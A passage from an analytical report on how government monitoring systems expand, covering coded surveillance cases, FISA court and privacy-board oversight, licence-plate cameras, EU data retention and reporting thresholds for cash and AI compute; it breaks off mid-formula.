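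This fits how the British parliament has sometimes renewed counterterrorism powers. In 2016 a committee took 32 minutes to consider a five-year extension of restrictions on terrorism suspects (University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*). But the experiment measured public opinion about a single policy, so it can't show how often legislatures renew such powers, let alone how often they widen them.

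### The cases so far

The next table uses the five dimensions of expansion to code 19 systems from the earlier sections. It illustrates how systems expand but does not estimate how often they do, because the systems were chosen for their interest rather than at random. It excludes the Luca app and the Henan health codes, where officials broke the rules. The last column applies Koops's stricter test, which excludes changes that were openly presented as new.

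| System | New purposes | New users | Wider coverage | Deeper collection | Weaker safeguards | Creep by the stricter test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danish DNA database | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Swedish preventive surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US wiretaps | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Arguable |
| CALEA | – | – | Yes | – | – | Arguable |
| Section 213 secret searches | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
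| Section 215 phone records | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Section 702 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| US bank reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Arguable |
| British councils' powers | – | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| TraceTogether | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| SafeWA | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Israeli phone tracking | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Arguable |
| German truck tolls | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | No |
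| US gun-buyer checks | – | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| SWIFT bank transfers | – | – | – | – | – | No |
| Test-ban sensors | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Nuclear safeguards | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| US census answers | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Arguable |
| US tax returns | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Arguable |

By the loosest test, which counts any expansion, 18 of the 19 systems (95%) expanded. By the stricter test, 7 (37%) clearly did, or 13 (68%) if the arguable cases are included. The systems are the same in each count, so the difference comes entirely from the definition. Anyone who quotes a rate of function creep should say which test they used.

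New purposes are the most common kind of expansion here, with 12 cases. Deeper collection is the rarest, with 3, though it may just be harder to notice. At least 11 of the 19 systems also became narrower or better protected in some way, which the table doesn't show. Britain, for example, restricted its councils in 2012. Some systems, including Section 702, expanded in one way while narrowing in another.

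### What rates are plausible?

The rate of function creep among large national security systems that run for decades is unlikely to be below about 10%. The table includes eight American systems that clearly or arguably underwent function creep. If those eight were less than 10% of the total, there would have to be more than 80 American systems of similar importance, which seems too many. This argument doesn't apply to small or obscure systems, where the rate could be much lower.

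A rate close to 100% is also implausible. The limits on German toll data and American gun-buyer records both withstood strong pressure from investigators, and researchers are least likely to hear about systems whose limits held. Any rate between about 10% and 80% would fit the evidence, which gives little reason to prefer a figure in the middle.

A better dataset would start from statute books rather than news reports or academic case studies. Researchers could list every monitoring power that several countries created over a period such as the 1980s and 1990s, and record what the law allowed and what ministers promised at the time. They would then follow each system for at least 25 years and note the date of every expansion or narrowing. Two people should code each case separately, using both a loose and a strict definition of expansion. The dataset should also include failed attempts to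 expand a system, because a system that stayed narrow despite pressure to expand it is stronger evidence of good design than one that nobody tried to expand.

This would be a lot of work, but feasible. If the true rate were 20%, a random sample of about 250 systems would be enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. But researchers couldn't list secret programmes, so any figure would apply only to systems that governments had made public.

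## What pushes monitoring systems to expand?

Nobody knows how often monitoring systems expand, but the cases give a fair idea of why they do. Existing systems are cheap to reuse, small expansions lead to larger ones, crises weaken limits, and agencies and their suppliers gain from wider use. Most of these pressures also acted on systems that stayed narrow, so none of them makes expansion inevitable.

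### Cost

Reusing a monitoring system costs much less than building one. Once a toll operator has recorded a truck's route for billing, it can pass the record to a detective at almost no cost. Without that record, the detective would have had to follow the truck.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what American federal agents would spend to follow a suspect for 28 days by different methods.

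| Method | Cost per hour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cars with an agent in each | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Most of the difference in cost is agents' pay. An agent costs about $50 an hour, and covertly following a car takes five agents in five cars around the clock. A GPS device takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, plus a $40 subscription. Following with five cars costs 770 times as much as using the GPS device.

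The estimates use phone company fees from 2009, and salaries have risen since the essay appeared. They also leave out the time agents spend studying the results and the price of the equipment. Leaving out equipment is appropriate here because an agency that already owns a system pays only for using it again.

Cost seems to explain how much authorities use a monitoring system better than it explains which uses the law allows. Congress kept adding to the list of crimes for which wiretaps are allowed, but wiretaps are expensive and their number has fallen. Bank reports are cheap to search, and agencies search them tens of millions of times a year. German toll data would also be cheap to search, but parliament has not let the police use it.

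Falling costs can even lead to new limits on monitoring. In 2012 all nine US Supreme Court justices agreed that police had conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The majority relied on police having physically attached the device, but five justices thought such long tracking could violate privacy in itself. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani suggested that courts step in whenever a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, though they admitted the number was somewhat arbitrary.

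### Slippery slopes

Cheap reuse can also change how people vote. In a 2003 article, the law professor Eugene Volokh studied how one decision makes another more likely. He later serialised the article in posts such as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022). One of his examples is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. In a modest version, the police record over the tapes every day and don't use face recognition. In a broader version, they keep the recordings and identify people's faces.

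Suppose 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want only the modest version, and 60% want the broader version but would settle for the modest one. Suppose 30% of each of the last two groups would vote against either version because of the expense. The table shows the support for each version.

| | Before any cameras exist | Once the cameras are up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modest version | 56% | – |
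| Broader version | 42% | 60% |

The broader version would lose at first. But if the town installs the modest version and upgrading it costs nothing extra, the broader version wins a few years later, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The voters who wanted only the modest version made this possible, because without their support the cameras would have lost with 42% of the vote.

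The numbers are invented, and they depend on the upgrade being free. A town could make it expensive, for instance by buying cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. Volokh also discusses the fear that registering guns would make them easier to confiscate, the same fear behind the FBI's 24-hour deletion rule for gun sales.

Some American police now use AI to analyse camera feeds in real time. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that this is a search under the Fourth Amendment, but says that courts have not yet settled the question.

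Volokh also describes mechanisms that don't depend on cost. In one, people who lack the time to study an issue may treat the existing law as a guide to what is right. In 2001 Congress debated whether to let investigators record which e-mail addresses and websites a person contacted. Both sides mostly argued about how closely this resembled recording the phone numbers a person dials, which the Supreme Court had allowed in 1979, and few people asked whether that decision had been right. In one survey, support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when people were told that Congress had already enacted them. This mechanism depends on people trusting the law, however. When Americans discovered how the NSA was using Section 215, many turned against it.

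Small changes also attract little attention. Voters have limited time for politics, and journalists would rather report a new policy than its sixth or seventh extension. The growth of the American wiretap list fits this pattern well, since Congress made some of the additions in laws about other subjects. But groups that expect a slippery slope may fight even trivial steps, as the American gun lobby does.

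Finally, a new policy can create a group that benefits from extending it. In 1994 California's prison guards gave $425,000 to Governor Pete Wilson, whose support for longer sentences meant more jobs for guards. Police forces that come to rely on a database may lobby for it in the same way. But a system can also create opponents, as when business groups came to oppose the American register of company owners.

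### Crises

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that wars and depressions enlarge the American government through a "ratchet". His five stages are normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality (quoted in a blog review, Lanke, 2014, *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*). The government gives up some of its new powers during retrenchment but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis.

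Economists objected that government spending doesn't always follow this pattern. Higgs replied in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (Independent Institute) that a crisis also leaves behind institutions and beliefs, which spending figures don't measure. For example, many Americans who served in government during the Second World War kept the contacts and attitudes they formed there, and shaped foreign policy for decades.

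Some lawyers make a similar argument about the powers of the executive. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, reject it because nobody has identified a mechanism that lets these powers rise in an emergency but stops them from falling afterwards. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power. They also point out that individual rights may have grown over time, which a theory of ever-growing state power tends to leave out.

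In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) accept that emergencies make new policies politically possible, but argue that many of these policies are good. Their examples include the abolition of slavery during the American Civil War and social security during the Great Depression. Vermeule (2008) adds that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, and that what matters is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

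Posner and Vermeule are right that nobody has demonstrated a general ratchet. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste* finds that regulation by US states grew by 0.41% in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and 0.72% in the second, and calls this ratcheting. But a ratchet concerns what happens after a crisis, and these figures stop before the pandemic ended.

Their objection that a mechanism is missing is weaker for monitoring systems than for government in general. Reusing an existing system costs little, which gives agencies a reason to keep one built for an emergency. The Israeli survey on interrogation also found that people were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one.

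Even so, crises don't reliably lead to expansion. Sweden refused to widen its surveillance law after the murder of its prime minister, and the US Justice Department kept the FBI out of gun-sale records shortly after the September 2001 attacks. Monitoring can also expand without a crisis, as it did when the Danish police began using their DNA database against burglars.

### Agencies

An intelligence agency that misses an attack soon faces public questions about who was responsible, but most of the innocent people whose records it searches never learn about it. Officials therefore have a reason to collect and search more than they need. The FBI's choice to search Section 702 data by default fits this pattern.

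Politicians could resist this expansion, but often don't. *Policing's Information Problem* says that American officials defer to the police because they trust them blindly, fear the police lobby and lack the information to judge whether police methods work.

Agencies can also have a financial reason to use a monitoring system more. When the IRS seized money from people who had split up their bank deposits, the proceeds generally went into a Treasury fund that helps pay for law enforcement. But the evidence for this pressure is weaker, because none of the cases so far shows an agency expanding a system mainly to protect its budget.

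These incentives can also change. After the scandal over the FBI's improper searches, agents had more reason to fear making one, and searches for Americans fell sharply.

### Vendors and licence-plate cameras

American police have used automatic licence-plate readers for about two decades. Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that 137,000 of them had been mapped by late August. Police can look up where a car has been, predict its route and see which other cars were nearby without asking a judge. Vendors promote the cameras as an affordable "force multiplier".

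The dominant vendor, Flock, lets police departments across the country share their records with each other. Each department that joins makes the network more useful to the rest, so Flock has a commercial reason to favour wide sharing. Police also get some equipment free. Lipton (2026), in *“Free” Surveillance Tech Still Comes At A High And Dangerous Cost*, says that gifts from vendors, federal agencies and wealthy donors bypass local oversight.

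Sharing soon brought in new users. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) reports that local officers were running nationwide searches on behalf of ICE, the immigration agency. Police around New York state did so too, according to *New York police agencies are searching Flock data to aid immigration enforcement* (Quinlan, 2026). Police also used the network to try to track and investigate a Texas woman who had had an abortion (Stanley, 2026, *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*).

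A monitoring system can serve a new purpose without anyone running a search. Maass (2026), in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, explains that Flock's license plate readers instantly compare every passing plate with "hotlists" of vehicles the police are looking for. Anyone who can add vehicles to a hotlist can therefore put the existing cameras to a new use.

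Whether this is function creep depends on what people had accepted. A lawyer who challenged the camera system in Norfolk, Virginia, in court told Software Engineering Daily (2025) that police policy allowed the cameras only for "a law enforcement purpose" and left each officer to decide what that meant. An immigration search could fit that wording, but residents who accepted cameras to catch car thieves may not have expected them to help with deportations. The cameras have also helped to catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers, according to CalMatters' *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026).

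Several states have now imposed limits on license plate cameras. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 restricts what police may use the cameras for and how long they may keep the data. In Connecticut, Flock can't share plate data for immigration enforcement, according to *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (Braga, 2026). *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) describes actions by Texas and Florida as a big blow to the camera networks.

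North Carolina, by contrast, has allowed license plate cameras on nearly every state road (Carscoops' *North Carolina Legalizes AI Plate Cameras On Nearly Every State Road* (2026)). California's legislature has failed five times to regulate them, most recently this year (CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026)).

Replacing Flock wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Stanley points out that ICE was already using a system run by a competitor, Motorola, in 2019. A company's interests also don't always favour expansion. For example, Apple declined to relax its phones' Bluetooth restrictions for the French government.

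### Precedent and lost safeguards

Each legal extension can be used to argue for the next, as happened with Sweden's surveillance acts and with the NSA's permission to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. Bradley (2013) describes a similar worry that emergency powers may create precedents that distort the law in normal times.

Legislators may also remove a safeguard because it limits results, even though safeguards are often meant to do that. Volokh describes a related pattern in which some people who would prefer marijuana to stay legal would rather see a ban enforced harshly than widely ignored. Sweden's parliament reasoned similarly in 2015, when it responded to a surveillance power's poor results by making the power easier to use, though it could have concluded that the power wasn't needed.

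A complicated limit may also collapse because it is too much trouble to apply, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* argues about compromise rules. For example, the US Supreme Court came within one vote of ending the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so difficult. Ending the exception would have increased freedom, so the collapse of a complicated rule can lead to more freedom as well as less.

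A precedent can also lead lawmakers to tighten the rules, as the German parliament did with the toll law after a court ordered the seizure of a truck's data.

### Why did some systems stay narrow?

The table compares two systems that gained new uses with two that resisted pressure from investigators.

| | TraceTogether | US tax returns | German truck tolls | US gun-buyer checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
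| Cheap to reuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investigators wanted the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressing reason | Murder | Deportation drive | Killing with a truck | September 2001 attacks |
| Existing law allowed the new use | Yes | Partly | No | No, according to the Justice Department |
| Political cost of allowing it | Low | Low | High | High |
| Result | New use | New use | Refused | Refused |

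Cost, demand from agencies and a pressing reason were present in all four cases, so they explain why there was pressure to expand better than they explain the outcome. The cases differ most clearly in their law and politics.

These two are hard to separate, because groups with political influence, such as American gun owners, can get stricter rules and keep them. The political costs in the table are also judgements made with hindsight, and four cases are too few to test the explanation properly.

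The growth of bank reporting is harder to explain, because the government expanded it for decades even though bank customers are numerous and many are wealthy. One possible reason is that banks are not allowed to tell customers when they report them as suspicious, so most of those customers never learn that they have anything to object to.

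## Do oversight bodies prevent expansion?

Most people under surveillance can't object to it because they don't know about it, like bank customers who never hear about reports on them. Oversight bodies exist partly to object on their behalf. They have had some success in making agencies follow existing rules, though often only after years of breaches. They have been worse at stopping legislatures from widening those rules.

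Oversight can happen at four points. A judge or official can approve surveillance in advance, and auditors can inspect it afterwards. A court can strike down the law that allows it, and legislators can decline to renew that law.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why Congress seemed to put so little effort into supervising federal agencies. They distinguished two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols waste time on conduct that nobody minds and sample too little to catch most violations.

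But fire-alarm oversight works only if someone notices the misuse. The bank depositors in Henan could see their health codes turn red, whereas most Americans learned about the bulk collection of their phone records from a leak. Oversight of secret surveillance therefore depends more on patrols, which can be limited. Before 2023, the Justice Department typically reviewed 90 days of searches in selected FBI field offices, and it reached some of the smaller offices only once every four years, according to PCLOB.

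### Approval by the surveillance court

From 1979 to 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court refused 11 of almost 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that the court's review had led to substantial changes in 24.4% of applications over three months. Official statistics later began to count such changes. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It approved 1,147 as proposed, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 (under 2%) completely. Together, the modified and refused applications made up 29% of the total.

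Even the fuller figures are hard to interpret. The court's lawyers read drafts and warn the government about likely objections, so the government can fix or withdraw a weak application before a judge rules on it. A low refusal rate could therefore mean careful applicants or a lenient court. Every approval also has the same weight in the rate, although one order in 2006 let the NSA collect the phone records of millions of people.

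The judges also depend on what the government tells them. The court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

Outside lawyers can correct some of this. The court normally heard only from the government until 2015, when Congress told it to appoint independent lawyers, called amici curiae, in cases that raised new or significant legal questions. Since 2024 it has had to appoint at least one for each yearly review of Section 702, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

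In 2025 these lawyers warned that collecting data on the drug trade could expose more information about Americans when the NSA vetted foreign travellers. The government responded by limiting what the NSA could pass on from its vetting searches. When the court approved the revised drug rules, it also required quarterly figures and random samples of searches for Americans, including the written reason for each search and its results. These restrictions were useful, but neither the lawyers nor the judges could reject the new purpose, because Congress had already authorised it.

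The 2024 Act also let certain congressional leaders attend the court's hearings. The Justice Department then barred observers from taking notes and restricted what they could tell colleagues. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee objected in November 2025.

### When the court said no

The court's most consequential refusal came in 2007. In January it let the government decide whether there was probable cause to believe that someone in a conversation was linked to al-Qaeda. In May, when the government asked for a renewal, the court insisted on making that decision itself for each target. The Bush administration complained that individual orders consumed too many resources and had created an "intelligence gap".

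Congress sided with the administration in August by passing a temporary law that let officials authorise surveillance of people abroad for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The court had to accept their procedures for avoiding purely domestic messages unless the government was "clearly erroneous" in judging them adequate. Section 702 replaced that law in 2008 and let the court review the procedures more fully, but it did not bring back court approval of individual targets.

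The case of the company that the court exempted from Section 702 in 2022 was similar. The government appealed and lost, and Congress then widened the definition. In both cases, judges enforced the existing law and agencies then had it changed.

### Audits at the FBI

The fall in the FBI's searches for Americans is ambiguous evidence for oversight, because agents may have given up some legitimate searches along with the improper ones. Batch searches, in which an agent runs many terms at once under a single justification, are a better test because errors became rare even as use grew. From 2019 to 2021, auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches. They have found only a few since September 2023, when the FBI began requiring a lawyer to approve every batch. Meanwhile, the number of searches run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025.

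The FBI also now considers field office leaders' compliance records when deciding their bonuses and promotions, and an agent who repeatedly makes careless searches can lose access to the data or be reassigned. The inspector general thought the disciplinary rules had probably helped but couldn't measure by how much.

Audits, however, cover only what an agency records. The FBI's uncounted "participants filter" went unnoticed for ten years, despite many inspections. High compliance also shows little about a programme's size. The NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time from mid-2021 to late 2024, while its number of targets grew.

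### The British commissioner

Britain combines advance approval and inspection in one office. Since 2017 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has led a group of judges who must approve most of the intrusive surveillance warrants ministers sign. If a judge refuses, the minister can ask the commissioner to reconsider but can't appeal further. Refusals are rare, which is as hard to interpret as the American court's record.

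The inspections have produced clearer results. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner about problems with a computer system that held intercepted material. Inspectors found that MI5 had lost proper control over who could copy the material and how long it was kept. The commissioner concluded that MI5 had broken the law, and required new safeguards. But a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the unlawful handling had begun in late 2014, so judges had been approving warrants based on incorrect assurances.

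The office has not prevented Parliament from widening the law. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the approval rules for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and gave the intelligence agencies more ways to use records of internet connections.

### European courts and data retention

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, in case investigators needed them. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in April 2014. The court objected that the directive covered people with no connection to crime and set no adequate limits on access.

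National governments tried to keep their own data retention laws. In July 2014 the British Parliament passed an emergency law in about a week to preserve retention. In Sweden the phone company Tele2 stopped keeping customers' records, and the regulator ordered it to resume. Disputes over both countries' laws reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2016 that member states could not make companies keep everyone's records to fight crime. States could require targeted retention to fight serious crime, but a court or independent body normally had to approve access to the records.

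Governments complied more fully with the rulings on access than with those on retention. Britain created the independent officials who now approve most requests from police and councils, but it kept broad powers to order retention. Sweden shortened its retention periods and moved approval from the police to prosecutors. Naarttijärvi, writing for Verfassungsblog, called this a step in the right direction but was unsure that prosecutors were independent enough. His doubt was reasonable, because in 2021 the Court of Justice had ruled that an Estonian prosecutor who directed investigations was not independent enough. For decades Swedish legislators had treated metadata as much less sensitive than the content of messages, and the rulings also forced them to stop.

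In a 2020 ruling meant to limit data retention, the Court of Justice accepted that a state could order general retention during a serious threat to national security. France's highest administrative court decided the next year that the country faced such a threat, so companies continued to keep everyone's records. The French court also let investigators of serious crime use these records kept for national security.

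Naarttijärvi considers the European courts the main limit on governments' surveillance ambitions, but says they tend to examine the safeguards rather than set outright limits. A government can often satisfy them by adding a safeguard to a power it wants to extend.

### Renewal votes

Congress has included an expiry date each time it has renewed Section 702, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it has generally used renewals to change the law. In 2018 Congress restricted some collection and searches. In 2024 it tightened the rules for the FBI but widened the programme in the same act. This year it let the law lapse, although collection continues for now.

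Critics can demand limits when a surveillance law comes up for renewal, but agencies can also ask for broader powers. Congress extended Section 702 to the drug trade as part of a renewal, and it might not have found time to pass a separate bill.

### The privacy board loses its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. Its members and staff can read classified files and publish what they find, but they can't order an agency to do anything. In September 2023 the board split three to two over Section 702. The majority wanted to require the surveillance court's approval for searches for information about Americans, and the two Republican members disagreed.

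In January 2025 President Trump removed all three members of that majority. He accused none of them of wrongdoing in his orders, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Only Beth Williams, who had been in the minority, remained. Without a quorum of three members, the board can't open or close projects.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Walton, who had once led the surveillance court, ordered the government to treat them as members again. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his view that letting a president dismiss members freely would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee.

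Six weeks later an appeals court suspended his order. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the law creating the board doesn't restrict the president's power to remove its members. The judges declined to infer a restriction, because the board gives advice and doesn't decide cases. LeBlanc and Felten argued that the removals had left the board unable to do its job, but the judges replied that the Supreme Court had not accepted a similar argument about two other agencies.

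The appeals court then put the case on hold to await a Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can dismiss that agency's commissioners at will. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling rested on the commission's power to regulate companies, judge cases and bring lawsuits. The privacy board does none of these things, so Congress may still be able to protect its members from dismissal if it does so explicitly. In November a lawyer at the Brennan Center was still urging the appeals court to preserve the board's independence (James, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

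The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum requirements as one way for Congress to restrain agencies that have lost their independence. That makes sense for a regulator, which can do less without a quorum. But the same requirement weakens an oversight body, because a president can escape its scrutiny by dismissing enough members to deny it a quorum.

### When an overseer favours more use

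The board's staff were able to publish their April 2026 report on Section 702 because the full board had approved the project in December 2024, shortly before the removals, and a policy adopted that October allowed publication without a vote. The staff found high compliance and judged that the 2024 reforms had helped protect privacy. They also warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely and the government vetting too few travellers.

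An overseer can reasonably say such things. The board's legal task is to weigh security against privacy, and the rules are working badly if fear of discipline stops an agent from making a justified search. The British commissioner expressed a similar worry about underuse in his report for 2017.

The evidence for these warnings is weak, however. The concern about searches rests mainly on anecdotes and witnesses' opinions, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why searches fell. The report identifies no threat that the FBI missed as a result. The staff say that current practice on travellers "may not be meeting congressional national security objectives", but they acknowledge that the law doesn't require the government to vet every traveller.

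The lack of a vote matters more than the warnings. In 2023 the public could compare the majority's arguments with the minority's. The 2026 report has no dissent, and because it covers only changes since 2023, it doesn't revisit the majority's proposal for court approval. Agencies that want looser rules can now cite their own watchdog's report, with no response from the members who would probably have disagreed.

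### Breaches and wider laws

The table shows how legislatures responded to some of the main objections from overseers.

| Year | Overseer's position | Legislature's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | US surveillance court wanted to approve each foreign target | Removed the requirement |
| 2014 | Privacy board called bulk phone records unlawful | Banned bulk collection in 2015 |
| 2014 | EU court struck down blanket retention | Britain passed its own retention law |
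| 2016 | EU court ruled against national retention laws | Britain and Sweden tightened access but kept much of the retention |
| 2022 | US surveillance court exempted a company | Widened the definition in 2024 |
| 2022 | US surveillance court criticised FBI searches | Tightened the rules in 2024 |
| 2023 | Privacy board majority wanted court approval of searches | House rejected a warrant rule on a tied vote in 2024 |

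These cases broadly suggest that oversight is better at reducing breaches than at stopping legislatures from widening the law. Congress acted on evidence that the FBI was breaking its rules, but it also changed the law when judges blocked something the agencies wanted. However, this is a sample of only seven well-known cases, and it leaves out expansions that agencies never requested because they expected resistance.

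The ban on bulk collection of phone records is the best counterexample, because the board's findings gave Congress a good reason to end the programme. But the board investigated only after the Snowden leak, and an appeals court had also ruled against the programme before Congress acted, so it is hard to say what the board would have achieved alone.

Oversight may even make some expansions easier, because legislators worry less about a power that is subject to audits and review by judges, and so may approve one they would otherwise have refused.

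How well an overseer can resist expansion also depends on who controls its members, money and information. Judges on the American surveillance court hold lifetime appointments to other federal courts, so a president can't dismiss them. Removing a British commissioner normally takes a vote in both houses of Parliament, but the prime minister appoints commissioners for three-year terms and the Home Office funds their work. All of these bodies get most of their information from the agencies. No single government controls the EU's Court of Justice, but its new rulings no longer bind Britain, which has left the EU.

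## What happens when a reporting threshold stays fixed while costs fall?

A fixed reporting threshold can widen a system's coverage without any action by an agency or a legislature, and oversight bodies mostly react to such actions. Inflation has widened American cash reporting this way for half a century, and cheaper computing could widen AI reporting much faster. AI reporting also has a problem that cash reporting doesn't, because better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computation. The same threshold can therefore cover more and more developers and still miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

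### Cash reports since 1972

When the Treasury set the threshold for currency transaction reports at $10,000, a typical American household earned less than that in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?* Using the consumer price index, GAO calculated that $10,000 then was equivalent to $72,880 in 2023 dollars. If prices have risen by about 3% a year since 2023, the equivalent is now close to $80,000.

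Businesses filed about 9 million cash reports in 1992, more than half of them for $20,000 or less, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993). They filed 12.9 million in 2002, 20.9 million in 2023 and 21.5 million in 2025. Besides inflation, filings rose because the government made more kinds of business file and bank software became better at adding up a customer's transactions over a day. Card payments and some exemptions for regular business customers reduced the number of reports. Still, GAO estimates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014, which would leave roughly 2 million for 2025.

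Nobody voted for or announced this growth in coverage, so it fits the "imperceptible" part of Koops's definition better than almost any other case so far. One could argue, though, about whether a system that receives more reports of the same kind has become a different system.

Even a modest increase in the threshold would greatly reduce the number of reports, because so many are for amounts just above it. GAO found that a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%. The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, proposed raising the threshold to $30,000 and adjusting it regularly for inflation. Anthony, the Cato Institute critic of bank reporting, has also urged regulators to index it. Congress had already ordered the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury hadn't reported back by July 2024.

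Most law enforcement agencies want to keep the threshold where it is. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and 52% thought a lower one would help. Some evidence supports them, since they open more reports of $20,000 or less than larger ones, because there are so many. But the agencies don't pay for the filing. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, while some banks and credit unions told GAO they spend between $10 and $81.

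### The $600 threshold

Congress met much more resistance when it lowered a different threshold openly. Payment apps and online marketplaces used to report a seller to the IRS only if the seller received more than $20,000 in a year from more than 200 transactions. In March 2021 Congress cut this to $600, with no minimum number of transactions. The IRS expected about 44 million forms, many about people who might owe no tax, and repeatedly postponed the full change. Congress restored the old threshold in July 2025, before the $600 rule had fully taken effect.

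FinCEN set the threshold in its order on cash reports near the southwest border at $200 in 2025, then raised it to $1,000 after public opposition and a lawsuit, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

These cuts were sudden as well as visible. Going from $20,000 to $600 is a 97% reduction in one step, whereas the cash threshold lost 86% of its value over 51 years. That decline required no new law, so people who might have opposed one never had the chance.

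### Compute thresholds in law

Most AI laws and bills use one of two numbers, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The European Commission can also designate models below it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | More duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as of March 2025 | 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million; also covers models distilled from a covered one |
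| FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress in July 2026 | 10²⁶ | More duties for developers with high revenue and AI spending |

The New York row describes an early State Senate version of the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can produce a capable model with much less computation.

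The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has two higher tiers, based on the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The bill went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). A separate Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require frontier AI above a compute threshold to undergo government testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

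Some rules set a threshold for computing clusters instead of training runs. President Biden's AI order, since revoked, covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough internal connections, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress used the same capacity to define the data centres it covered. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. As chips get faster, a cluster needs fewer of them to reach this threshold, so it also covers smaller operators over time.

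### Cheaper computing

The cost of crossing a compute threshold is

C(t) = T × p(t)

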